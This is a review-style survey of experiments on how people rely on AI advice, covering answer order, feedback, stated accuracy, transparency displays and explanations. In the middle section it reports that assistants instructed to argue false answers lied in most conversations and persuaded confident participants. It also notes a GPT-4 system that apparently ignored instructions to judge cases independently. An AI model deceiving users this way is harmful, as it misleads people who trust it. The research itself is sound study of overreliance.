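The largest effect of order on resistance to bad advice was found in a study of trainee teachers. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 160 trainees to answer before or after seeing AI recommendations about classroom situations, and another 80 to work without AI. Participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct if both matched an expert panel's choices. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

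| Recommendation | Correct when answering first | Correct when seeing the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation copied misleading recommendations in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the recommendation first. They were about as accurate with misleading advice as trainees without AI were. When their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was good, they switched to the right answer at least 36% of the time. Answering first thus helped trainees tell good advice from misleading advice, as well as making them more cautious. However, trainees who saw the recommendation first also had to reread the scenario before their final answer, so the two procedures differed in more than their order.

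Seeing the AI's answer first mattered less in a trial with physicians and a good system. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians work through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Those who answered first did revise some of their answers after consulting the AI. Their score on those parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

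The advantage may have another cause. When physicians answered first, the AI saw their answers, and the researchers noticed signs that it did not analyse those cases independently, although they had instructed it to. These physicians may therefore have received a less useful second opinion.

Kokje and colleagues found no significant overall difference between showing the AI's answer immediately and showing it only when it contradicted the person's answer. A weakness of the second method is that no warning appeared when a person and the AI made the same mistake, so the mistake stood. Final answers matched a wrong AI prediction in 2.8% of all decisions under this method, compared with 2.1% when people saw the AI's answer immediately.

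The case for requiring a first answer therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. In Yan's experiment, answering first raised accuracy by 16.2 points under misleading advice and lowered it by 1.0 point under good advice. If both figures are right, the requirement improves overall accuracy when more than about 6% of the recommendations are misleading. But the estimate for good advice is imprecise. If the true loss is around 12 points, which is possible, more than 40% of the recommendations would have to be misleading for the requirement to help overall.

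## Assistants that were always right or always wrong

Most users don't know how often a system is wrong, but they might learn this by using it for a while. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four preregistered experiments. People discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that had so far been right every time, half the time or never.

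### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It falls.) The questions were deliberately tricky, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

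Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI system by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the system which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the correct answer, a "mixed" one did so twice, and an "unhelpful" one never did. Every assistant agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, the assistant always opposed that answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

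None of the samples consisted of experts. The first three experiments used 671 psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used 263 adults recruited online. They earned nothing extra for correct answers. The table shows how often they switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Participant's original answer | Feedback | Helpful so far | Mixed so far | Unhelpful so far |
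|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Confident, right or wrong (experiment 4) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 100 people in the two groups without feedback, the helpful assistant could also have had a real advantage of up to about 10 points, far less than its 46-point advantage with feedback.

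### Trusting the adviser or the advice

In the third experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong, and the participants had started out with the right answer and an average confidence of 95%. Even so, 67% of the people with a helpful assistant accepted its bad advice and gave up a right answer, compared with a fifth of those with an unhelpful one.

They weren't necessarily foolish to do so, since an adviser that has just been right four times, including twice when it contradicted them, deserves some credit. But people learned from the feedback which assistant to trust, not which of its answers to trust. In Lee and See's terms, feedback improved the resolution of their trust, which now changed with the assistant's record, but not the specificity of that trust.

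An earlier face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, described by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had a similar result. After a round of only correct AI predictions, with feedback on their performance, people relied on the AI more and made more mistakes when it was wrong.

The first and fourth experiments allow a rough estimate of discrimination (d′), because the assistant's fifth answer was right for about half of the participants. In the first experiment, which used the questions people had felt least sure about, they switched to 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones (d′ = −0.2, acceptance bias c = −0.8). They accepted most advice and couldn't tell good from bad. In the fourth, where people felt more confident, they switched to 78% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones (d′ = 0.44,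 c = −0.55).

Jones and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled conversations from all four experiments. They estimate that arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood made the assistant only about 1 point more persuasive with participants who had been 50% confident, but 17 points more persuasive with those who had been 90% confident. Knowing something about a subject makes it easier to resist a false argument. But confidence is a poor sign of knowledge on questions like these, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

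### Does trust start high and only fall?

In the fourth experiment, people switched to the assistant's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them. By the end, the rate was 90% for the helpful assistant, which was not a significant rise, and had fallen to 55% for the mixed one. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as it proved reliable, but they conclude that trust in these assistants "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

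This is what one would expect of reasonable people who start with a high opinion of AI. *The Belief Update Gate*, by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), uses a standard formula for how someone should revise their estimate of an AI's accuracy after seeing it succeed and fail:

new estimate = (S × old estimate + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

S is the number of observations that the person's old estimate is worth. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 90% of the time and S is 10. Four successes raise the estimate to only 93%, because it was already close to 100%, but four failures lower it to 64%.

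The formula also helps explain why 61% of participants in the first experiment followed the assistant again just after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row. If they thought their own answer had a 60% chance of being right and the assistant's still had a 64% chance, they should slightly favour the assistant when the two disagreed. Someone whose high opinion of AI carried only as much weight as one observation would lower the assistant's chance to 18% and should ignore it. The researchers also estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance, since they were so unsure to begin with.

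However, "lost rather than gained" doesn't fit all of the results, because a good record can raise reliance that isn't already near its maximum. In the third experiment, people followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time without feedback and 67% with it, so learning that it had been right seems to have greatly raised their reliance. In the fourth, the 83% starting point is too high for a fair comparison, because most of the assistant's first answers were right but only half of its last ones were. Measured from the first conversation with the mixed assistant, which was right half the time, reliance on the helpful one rose from 74% to 90%.

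Individuals also revise their opinions less smoothly than averages suggest. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 tasks, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate did not change. On average, people changed their estimates by about half as much as the formula recommends, but when they did change them, it was by almost the full amount.

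Many of the unchanged estimates may be sensible. In the example above, a single success should raise the estimate only from 90% to 90.9%, a change few people would bother to report, while a single failure should lower it to 82%. People were indeed more likely to change their estimate when the result contradicted it.

### One-line hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, half of the participants saw a one-line message instead of having a conversation. The message named an answer without giving a reason. With feedback, 25% followed this hint if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

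Conversation made the assistant far more persuasive, but there was no clear sign that it helped people work out how reliable the assistant was, even though five minutes of questions should give someone a better chance to expose a bad argument than a single line does. A person who can't check an answer can judge it by little except how fluent and confident the adviser sounds, and a language model can sound that way whether it is right or wrong. When the models argued for a false answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. Participants were also more likely to give in when the assistant flattered them in its first message, but flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

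In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another person instead of GPT-5. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped the human. In the last conversation, participants followed the helpful AI 90% of the time and the mixed AI 55% of the time. They followed helpful human advisers 51% of the time and mixed ones 45% of the time.

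The AI was compared with other participants, not with human experts. These human advisers often knew no more than the person they were advising and had to defend whatever answer they were given. Even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. An explanation like that would be unlikely to inspire trust, even if feedback showed that the adviser's answer was right.

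People may even have been slightly better at telling right advice from wrong when it came from humans. In the last conversation, they switched to 65% of the humans' right answers and 33% of their wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.83 and a c of about zero. The d′ for the AI was 0.44. The difference in how much being right helped the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant, but it would make sense if most people are worse than GPT-5 at defending something false.

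### When experts can supply their own feedback

Outside a laboratory, nobody tells people the right answer after each conversation. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial or dietary advice may arrive late, that a failed job application may have many causes, and that some historical or political questions are never settled. People also mostly ask for advice about things they don't know.

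An expert can partly make up for this by comparing the system's answers with their own. On two-choice questions, an expert who is right 95% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate system on 86% of questions, but with a 50%-accurate one on only 50%, if their errors are independent of the system's. The expert will soon notice the difference. Someone who is right half the time will agree with both systems on half the questions, so they can't use agreement to judge which is more accurate.

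The students were in the second position because the researchers chose questions that each student had answered correctly half of the time, and every assistant agreed with the student in two of the first four conversations. This design removed the cue that experts would find most useful, so the results without feedback are probably a poor guide to how a specialist would judge a system in their own field.

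Comparing answers this way fails even for experts when they and the system make the same mistakes, as the family physicians in Madrid and their AI copilot often did. It also fails when the system is better than the expert, because when they disagree, the expert is more likely to be wrong. And it is useless if the expert has no opinion of their own, for instance about a sensor reading that they can't take any other way.

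Later events can help people judge a system's advice, but they often reveal only one kind of error. A radiologist who follows up a mark on a mammogram will usually find out from a biopsy whether it was cancer. If the system leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist sends the patient home, the mistake may not be discovered for years. Radiologists may therefore learn a lot about a system's false alarms but very little about the tumours it misses.

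Noticing errors may not be enough to make students trust an assistant less, either. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback adopted 81% of the true answers that contradicted theirs but only 48% of the false ones, so they evidently found something wrong with the false arguments. Yet by the fifth conversation they trusted the unhelpful assistant as much as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

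Students who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy demanding thinking resisted persuasion somewhat better. The self-ratings are weak evidence about real experts, since only 3% of them were "advanced". The very experienced radiologists whom Kim and colleagues tested did resist false marks.

Participants' stated opinions of the assistants also didn't match how much they relied on them. In the first experiment, participants who had received feedback gave the unhelpful assistant an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its last piece of advice. The survey also asked about errors and likeability, but not transparency. Even without feedback, students in the second experiment correctly judged that the helpful assistant was wrong less often than the other two, but they followed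 all three equally.

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, by Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), appears to contradict the finding that people need feedback. People judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, with help from an AI whose accuracy they did not know. They agreed with a 90%-accurate AI 63% of the time and with a 10%-accurate one 48% of the time. The researchers conclude from this that people recognize an AI's quality from its decisions.

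Most of that gap would have appeared even if everyone had ignored the AI. People working alone judged about 56% of the faces correctly, so they would have agreed with the good AI on about 55% of faces and with the bad one on about 45%. The good AI raised agreement by about 8 points and the bad one by about 3. This difference is some evidence that people were sensitive to the AI's accuracy, but much less than the original gap would imply.

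### Stated and observed accuracy

People who can't measure a system's accuracy themselves can be told what it is. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much a stated accuracy matters once people have seen the system at work. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

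The researchers told some workers that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate and told others nothing, but everyone saw the same predictions. Workers who had heard 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often. Halfway through, each worker saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy still affected how often workers switched, but it explained only about 1.4% of the variation, down from 6.1%.

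In a second experiment, the model was only 55% accurate in the first half. After that, whether the researchers had originally said 60% or 90% made no detectable difference. A third experiment confirmed that observed accuracy affected reliance whether the stated figure was 50% or 90%. According to an exploratory analysis, people mostly compared the model's score with their own and trusted it more if the model had done better than they had.

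The workers never learned which individual predictions were right, but a single summary score was enough to change how much they relied on the system. This is encouraging for workplaces that can audit a system occasionally but can't check every case, although an overall score doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

Stated accuracy had less effect in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, who asked 94 students whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The students judged some pairs without AI and others with predictions from an AI labelled as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The AI's true accuracy was about 93% under all three labels. The students' performance did not differ significantly between the labels.

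The students may have noticed that the 70% label was wrong. A student who judges 90% of the pairs correctly would agree with this AI on about 84% of them, but would agree with an AI that really was 70% accurate on only 66%. Even so, the students did worse when the AI was wrong than without AI. Kokje and colleagues treat this as a sign of overreliance, but only 14 pairs came with wrong predictions, and pairs that confuse an AI are probably harder for people too.

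Disclosure matters more when people can't judge the answers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI guessed correctly on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, and random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

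When participants didn't know how accurate the AI was, the worst version lowered their success rate below that of their own first guesses. Telling them its accuracy prevented this. The best version helped them whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation is that people assumed the AI would be good, so they needed a warning only when it wasn't. People also started with high expectations in the conversations with chatbots. An accuracy of 20% is also unusually easy to act on, because it is worse than guessing.

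People find more realistic accuracy figures harder to use. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju found that explaining a system's accuracy with familiar analogies was not enough to make people rely appropriately on its loan predictions, possibly because they overestimated their own ability. The German dermatologists who ignored an AI that they knew to be about 80% accurate may have had the same problem. Showing the model's confidence in each prediction could in principle help people spot the bad ones, but Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that the confidence shown generally affected people's willingness to follow a model less than its overall accuracy did.

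### One serious mistake at the end

Two systems with the same accuracy can also leave very different impressions. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 online participants 14 images each, with an AI's classifications. Participants imagined they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Most saw the AI raise one false alarm, which was either serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no errors. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

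Trust averaged 3.03 when the AI made serious errors and 3.27 when it made minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Lower trust after a serious error is reasonable if trust should reflect how much harm a system might do, not just how often it is wrong. The timing of an error is harder to justify as a reason for lower trust, unless the user suspects that the system is getting worse, since one error in 14 is the same error rate wherever it falls. A late error leaves little chance for correct answers to restore trust, and it is freshest in people's minds when they fill in the questionnaire. Freel and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well.

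The evidence is fairly weak, though. When the researchers left out the participants who saw no errors, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant. They found significant differences between individual conditions only in the military setting, but the overall analysis did not show that the two settings differed. They also measured trust only once and did not measure reliance, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next session or change what people do.

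An error can affect trust this way only if the user notices it. Freel and colleagues' participants could see that a harmless image had set off an alarm. The first-responder trainers, however, saw a display that supported the wrong suggestion, and their trust held steady afterward.

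## Whether people see an inaccurate system as less transparent

Pretolesi and colleagues expected the first-responder trainers to rate the system as less transparent after it gave them a wrong suggestion, but the trainers' ratings stayed high. Two hypotheses make different predictions about such ratings.

One possibility is that a wrong suggestion makes a system seem less transparent because its reasons don't fit what the user sees. If a program calls a mole suspicious because of its ragged edge, but the edge is clearly smooth, a dermatologist may feel that they no longer understand how the program works. Another possibility is that people judge transparency by the interface. The screen shows an estimate and a reason whether the advice is right or wrong, so users should rate the system as equally transparent in both cases.

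Both hypotheses predict no change among people who miss the error. They differ only in what they predict for people who notice it, so experimenters can't tell from a stable average which hypothesis is right unless they also know who noticed.

Noticing an error could even make a system seem more transparent. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an explanation revealed that an image classifier recognized wolves only by the snow in the background. Participants then trusted the classifier less, but they presumably understood it better.

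### What transparency ratings measure

Many questionnaires on perceived transparency come from research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Pu, Chen and Hu's widely used ResQue framework covers the quality of the recommendations, the interface and users' attitudes. Its questions include whether users understood why the system recommended the items and whether the system explained its recommendations. Pretolesi and colleagues planned to use ResQue with an early prototype of their training system, and adapted the trainers' transparency questions from research on recommender systems and explainable AI.

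A trainer who realized that the stress display was false might answer the two ResQue questions differently. They could still agree that the system had explained its suggestion, because the screen showed a reason, but no longer agree that they understood why the system made that suggestion. The first hypothesis is therefore more plausible for questions about understanding, and the second for questions about what the system showed. Averaging the answers to both kinds of question could hide a change in one of them.

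In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025), 240 people read about a human, a "white-box" AI or a "black-box" AI that would process their data, then gave it a single transparency rating from 1 to 7. The white-box AI averaged 5.19 and the black-box AI 3.92, although participants had seen no output from either. The human scored 5.41, even though nobody can inspect a person's reasoning as an engineer can inspect a simple program. A description alone can evidently change these ratings by more than a point, which gives some support to the second hypothesis.

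Ratings of other qualities can't be used to measure perceived transparency, because even closely related ratings don't always change together. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people rated a system as significantly more reliable after seeing visual explanations of its advice, but their ratings of its accuracy did not rise significantly.

### Few direct tests

Very few experiments vary whether a system's advice is right and also measure how transparent people find it. The experiment with trainers did both, but with only 17 people. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the transparency of every recommendation, right or wrong. The published trust score was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations, but it averages the transparency ratings with two others, so it doesn't show how much transparency alone differed.

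The transparency ratings may also have fallen by 0.77 points. But if they didn't fall at all, the other two ratings could have produced the same result by falling about 1.16 points each. Analyzing the transparency ratings separately would probably be the best test available, although the clinicians gave all three ratings on the same screen, so a poor overall impression could have lowered all of them.

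Most of the other evidence is about how accuracy and displayed transparency affect trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people used an adviser that varied in reliability and in how much detail it displayed. They apparently based their trust on how well the adviser performed. Trust averaged 3.14 with the reliable adviser and 2.30 with the unreliable one, and the level of detail made no significant difference.

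The results were almost the reverse in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, in which pairs of people worked with a software agent. They trusted the agent less when it communicated less. When it was less reliable, they took longer to respond and rated performance lower, but the number of its suggestions they accepted did not change significantly. People may have found it harder to judge the agent's accuracy in this task and so relied mostly on how it communicated.

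Two papers from 2018 examine the reverse relationship, how explanations affect perceived accuracy. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) tested a program that classified people's experiences as positive or negative based on their writing. Showing how the program worked made it seem more accurate to some people and less accurate to others. The explanation helped people who had no theory of how the program worked, but those who already had one tended to fixate on the program's flaws.

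*What Are You Hiding?* (2018) reports that seeing how the program worked lowered its perceived accuracy when its answer matched what the user expected, but limited the drop in perceived accuracy when the answer didn't match. An unexpected answer therefore affects how people judge a system, as the first hypothesis assumes. But these experiments measured perceived accuracy, so they don't show that the system also seemed less transparent.

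### The search-and-rescue robot

Another of the six studies that Pretolesi and colleagues bring together is sometimes relevant here because it measured both perceived transparency and trust. Thirty-six people operated a semi-autonomous robot that searched a dangerous industrial site for survivors. The robot suggested paths or possible targets, displayed its uncertainty and prompted the operator to decide. Each participant used one of four interfaces: a flat map, a three-dimensional view on a screen, a virtual-reality headset, or a headset that showed the site as a model on a table.

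After the task, participants rated trust, transparency, explainability, workload, difficulty, performance and "negative effects" such as motion sickness. The flat map scored higher on explainability than virtual reality, but neither transparency nor trust differed significantly between the interfaces. Stepwise regression, which searches a set of measures for those that best predict an outcome, selected transparency and negative effects as predictors of trust. Surprisingly, participants who found the robot more transparent trusted it less, after adjustment for negative effects.

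The adjusted R² was 0.116, so the two predictors accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust, after a correction for the small sample. If this figure is for the model with both predictors, the p-value of the whole model is about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even that p-value is too low, because it doesn't account for the search. If the procedure could choose among the six other ratings, and all six were unrelated to trust and to one another, at least one would still look significant 26% of the time. Stepwise regression is fine for generating ideas, but researchers need new data to test them.

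The negative sign may also depend on the adjustment. Participants who reported more negative effects rated the robot as less transparent. If this correlation was −0.5 and the correlation between negative effects and trust was −0.24, the published fit would imply a correlation of about −0.17 between transparency and trust. Chance could easily produce a correlation that weak in a sample of 36. Pretolesi and colleagues don't report the correlation between transparency and trust.

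They suggest that seeing too much of a system's workings can make it seem less reliable. But they measured only how transparent the robot seemed and did not vary how much of its workings participants saw. Participants who understood the robot well might have trusted it less because they knew its weaknesses, or cautious participants might have studied the display more closely and so found it clearer.

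Perceived transparency may also have opposing effects on trust. *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees' Trust* reports that it raised trust by making an AI seem more effective, but also lowered trust by making people uncomfortable. The overall effect could therefore be positive in one setting and negative in another. The robot study can't test this explanation, because motion sickness is a different kind of discomfort.

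Pretolesi and colleagues report no comparison between accurate and inaccurate robots, so their regression provides no evidence about whether errors make a system seem opaque. It is also only weak evidence about how perceived transparency relates to trust.

### A simulated cancer search

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, varied accuracy and displayed transparency separately. Displayed transparency meant only whether the participants knew how accurate the system was.

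About 640 people without medical training searched 200 mammograms for cancer. Only 12 of the images contained one. The simulated system drew a red box around suspicious areas, and it correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. Half of the people who used it learned this percentage beforehand. Another 44 participants searched without any boxes.

People missed fewer cancers with the more accurate systems, but knowing a system's accuracy did not change how many they missed. Knowing this did lead to more false alarms with the 33% and 67% systems, but not with the 83% system. Kunar and colleagues conclude that this kind of transparency impaired performance and may lead people to trust a system too much.

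The comparison with people who had no boxes suggests instead that knowing the system's accuracy removed a benefit of the boxes, returning false alarms to roughly the level expected without the system. People who knew the accuracy did not raise significantly more false alarms than people without boxes, whichever system they used. The only group that differed significantly from people without boxes in false alarms used the 33% system without knowing its accuracy, and that group raised fewer.

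Perhaps people who didn't know the accuracy took the lack of a box as a sign that the image was normal. This would have prevented some false alarms, because 141 of the 188 healthy images had no box. People who knew that the system missed most cancers would have had less reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. But then they should also have found more of the unmarked cancers, and they didn't. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped using the less accurate systems, but say they can't tell because they didn't ask participants what they thought of the systems.

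The stated percentage was also easy to misunderstand. It was the share of cancers that the system marked, whereas a person looking at a red box needs to know how likely that box is to contain a cancer:

| Stated accuracy | Cancers correctly marked | Boxes in total | Boxes that marked a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 of 12 | 55 | 7% |
| 67% | 8 of 12 | 57 | 14% |
| 83% | 10 of 12 | 58 | 17% |

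Even with the best system, about five boxes out of six were wrong. A participant who took "83%" to mean the chance that a box was right would have trusted the boxes far too much. This mistake can't explain the main result, though, because it should have caused the most false alarms with the 83% system, where knowing the accuracy had no effect.

So the experiment provides good evidence that a true statement about accuracy can change decisions without improving them. It can't show whether the less accurate systems seemed less transparent, because Kunar and colleagues did not measure perceived transparency. Their d′ measures how well people told cancers from healthy tissue, whereas the d′ used so far measures how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones.

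### A display that could expose the mistake

People can use a percentage to judge how often to expect errors, but not to locate them. In a series of Australian experiments on uncrewed vehicles, the displays contained enough information for people to find every error.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each chose between two vehicles for 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route. An automated adviser recommended one of the two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect.

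For half the missions, students saw only how much weight the adviser gave to each factor. For the other half, they also saw its calculations as bar graphs, with a symbol for each condition included. If the adviser left rain on the route out of its calculations, students could catch the mistake by noticing that the rain symbol was on the map but not on the graph.

| | Basic display | Detailed display |
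|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

The detailed display helped students recognize good advice but barely helped them reject bad advice. Their discrimination improved, which would have raised the share of wrong advice they rejected by about five percentage points if c had stayed at −0.25. But they also became more inclined to accept the adviser's recommendations, and this change in c cancelled most of that gain.

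The change, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe as a greater bias towards agreeing, was not necessarily a mistake. If an adviser is right 75% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is about −0.6 for someone with the lower d′ and −0.5 for someone with the higher one. Students were too reluctant to accept advice with either display, but the detailed one brought them closer to the best threshold. Their share of correct decisions rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. However, if accepting wrong advice could lead to deaths, accepting right advice more often would do little to make up for those errors.

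Students could have made much better use of the display. Every wrong recommendation came with a visible error in the calculation, while only 10% of the right ones did. A student who rejected only the recommendations with a visible error would have made the correct choice on 92.5% of the missions.

The students probably didn't compare the map and the graph every time. Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average with the detailed display and 11.7 seconds with the basic one, so students seem to have used the graphs to save effort. Glancing at a graph that favours one vehicle is much easier than checking whether every symbol on the map is also in the graph. The harmless errors made checking even harder, because a student who found a missing symbol still had to work out whether it mattered.

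About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They knew that these labels meant 60% and 90% confidence. The labels were accurate, but they did not improve the students' overall performance. When the adviser was highly confident, students accepted more right advice but rejected only 64% of wrong advice, compared with 74% when it was somewhat confident. Their d′ was nearly the same in both cases. Students could use the labels to decide how readily to accept a recommendation, but not to find any mistake in it.

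*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would pay more attention to the detailed display if they had chosen to see it. Across two experiments, 161 students chose it for only 41% of the missions, although there was no penalty for doing so. In the first experiment, they mostly chose it for missions they expected to be difficult, and raising the stakes made no difference. In the second, 24% never chose it. Letting people choose did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

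The two experiments also did not clearly reproduce the benefit of a detailed display that everyone had to see, so the researchers combined them with four earlier ones. Across all six, the detailed display improved d′, increased trust and led people to accept more correct advice, but on average it did not lead them to reject more wrong advice.

The experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft is an exception among the earlier ones. A detailed display did help people reject wrong advice when they knew that the adviser was relatively unreliable, but not when they knew that it was highly reliable. This makes sense if people look for errors only when they expect to find some. Such displays would then be less useful with very accurate systems, because users have the least reason to check their advice.

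Both papers measured trust and usability but not perceived transparency, so they don't show whether wrong advice made the adviser seem less transparent. They do show that a detailed display can increase people's trust in a system without making them any better at rejecting its mistakes.

### Reasons that people can check

A displayed reason helps people catch errors only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong, and if they can check it against something other than the system's output. The graphs in the vehicle experiments met both conditions, because a missing symbol usually meant bad advice and students could look for that symbol on the map. The wolf explanation also met them, because people can see that snow is not part of a wolf.

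Many reasons meet neither condition. If a system can produce an equally plausible reason for either answer, the reason is no evidence that the answer is right. An adviser that is right 80% of the time is still right 80% of the time when it gives such a reason. A reason can also accurately reflect the system's calculations and still fail to support the answer, as when the trainers' system cited a false stress reading.

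*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* compares two ways of making people more doubtful.

The 210 participants in that 2026 experiment rated, from 0 to 100, how likely an AI's placements on a board were to be correct. The average rating was 77.6 when the AI used generic wording, 56.1 when it hedged, and 53.7 when people could see the board. Hedging also made the AI seem much less confident, but showing the board hardly changed how confident it seemed (83.3, compared with 85.5 for generic wording). People who saw the board could doubt a placement because of where it was, however confident the AI sounded. Hedging can help people tell right placements from wrong ones only if the AI hedges more when it is wrong.

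In their own experiment, Sadeghi and colleagues asked 162 people to classify items that were hard to judge, with help from a system called SAL3. Participants gave an answer, saw SAL3's answer and could then change their own. They didn't know that SAL3 chose at random and was right half the time. One group saw only SAL3's answers, while the other also saw plausible explanations. An algorithm wrote these to justify whatever answer SAL3 gave, so they could only reassure participants.

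People who saw the explanations switched to SAL3's answer significantly more often, felt more confident in their final answers and trusted the system more. The explanations justified both right and wrong answers, so they didn't help people tell which were right. The extra switching may not have reduced accuracy much, because people who are close to guessing are only slightly less accurate when they follow a random adviser, but the extra confidence was unjustified either way.

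Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations have the most influence when people can't easily judge the answer, and that people who can judge it tend to ignore the explanation and go by how well the system performs. This would help explain the results of *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024). The researchers asked 500 people to search a map of social media posts for signs of an epidemic. Those with AI help saw suggested posts either as plain dots or with a keyword, a confidence percentage or both. Adding this information changed neither how often people used the suggestions nor how much they trusted them. People could read any post by moving the cursor over it, so they hardly needed a keyword to judge whether it was about illness.

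Participants in that experiment used more suggestions in the harder task, although the AI was less accurate in it. Ha and colleagues call this overreliance, but it may have been sensible. Only about 9% of the posts in the harder task were about illness, compared with 36% in the easier one. Relevant posts were therefore harder to find without help, so even a mediocre suggestion could be worth following up.

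### Whether people read the reasons

A reason people could check is useless if they don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation, presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

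To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. Across all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's output 44.8% of the time.

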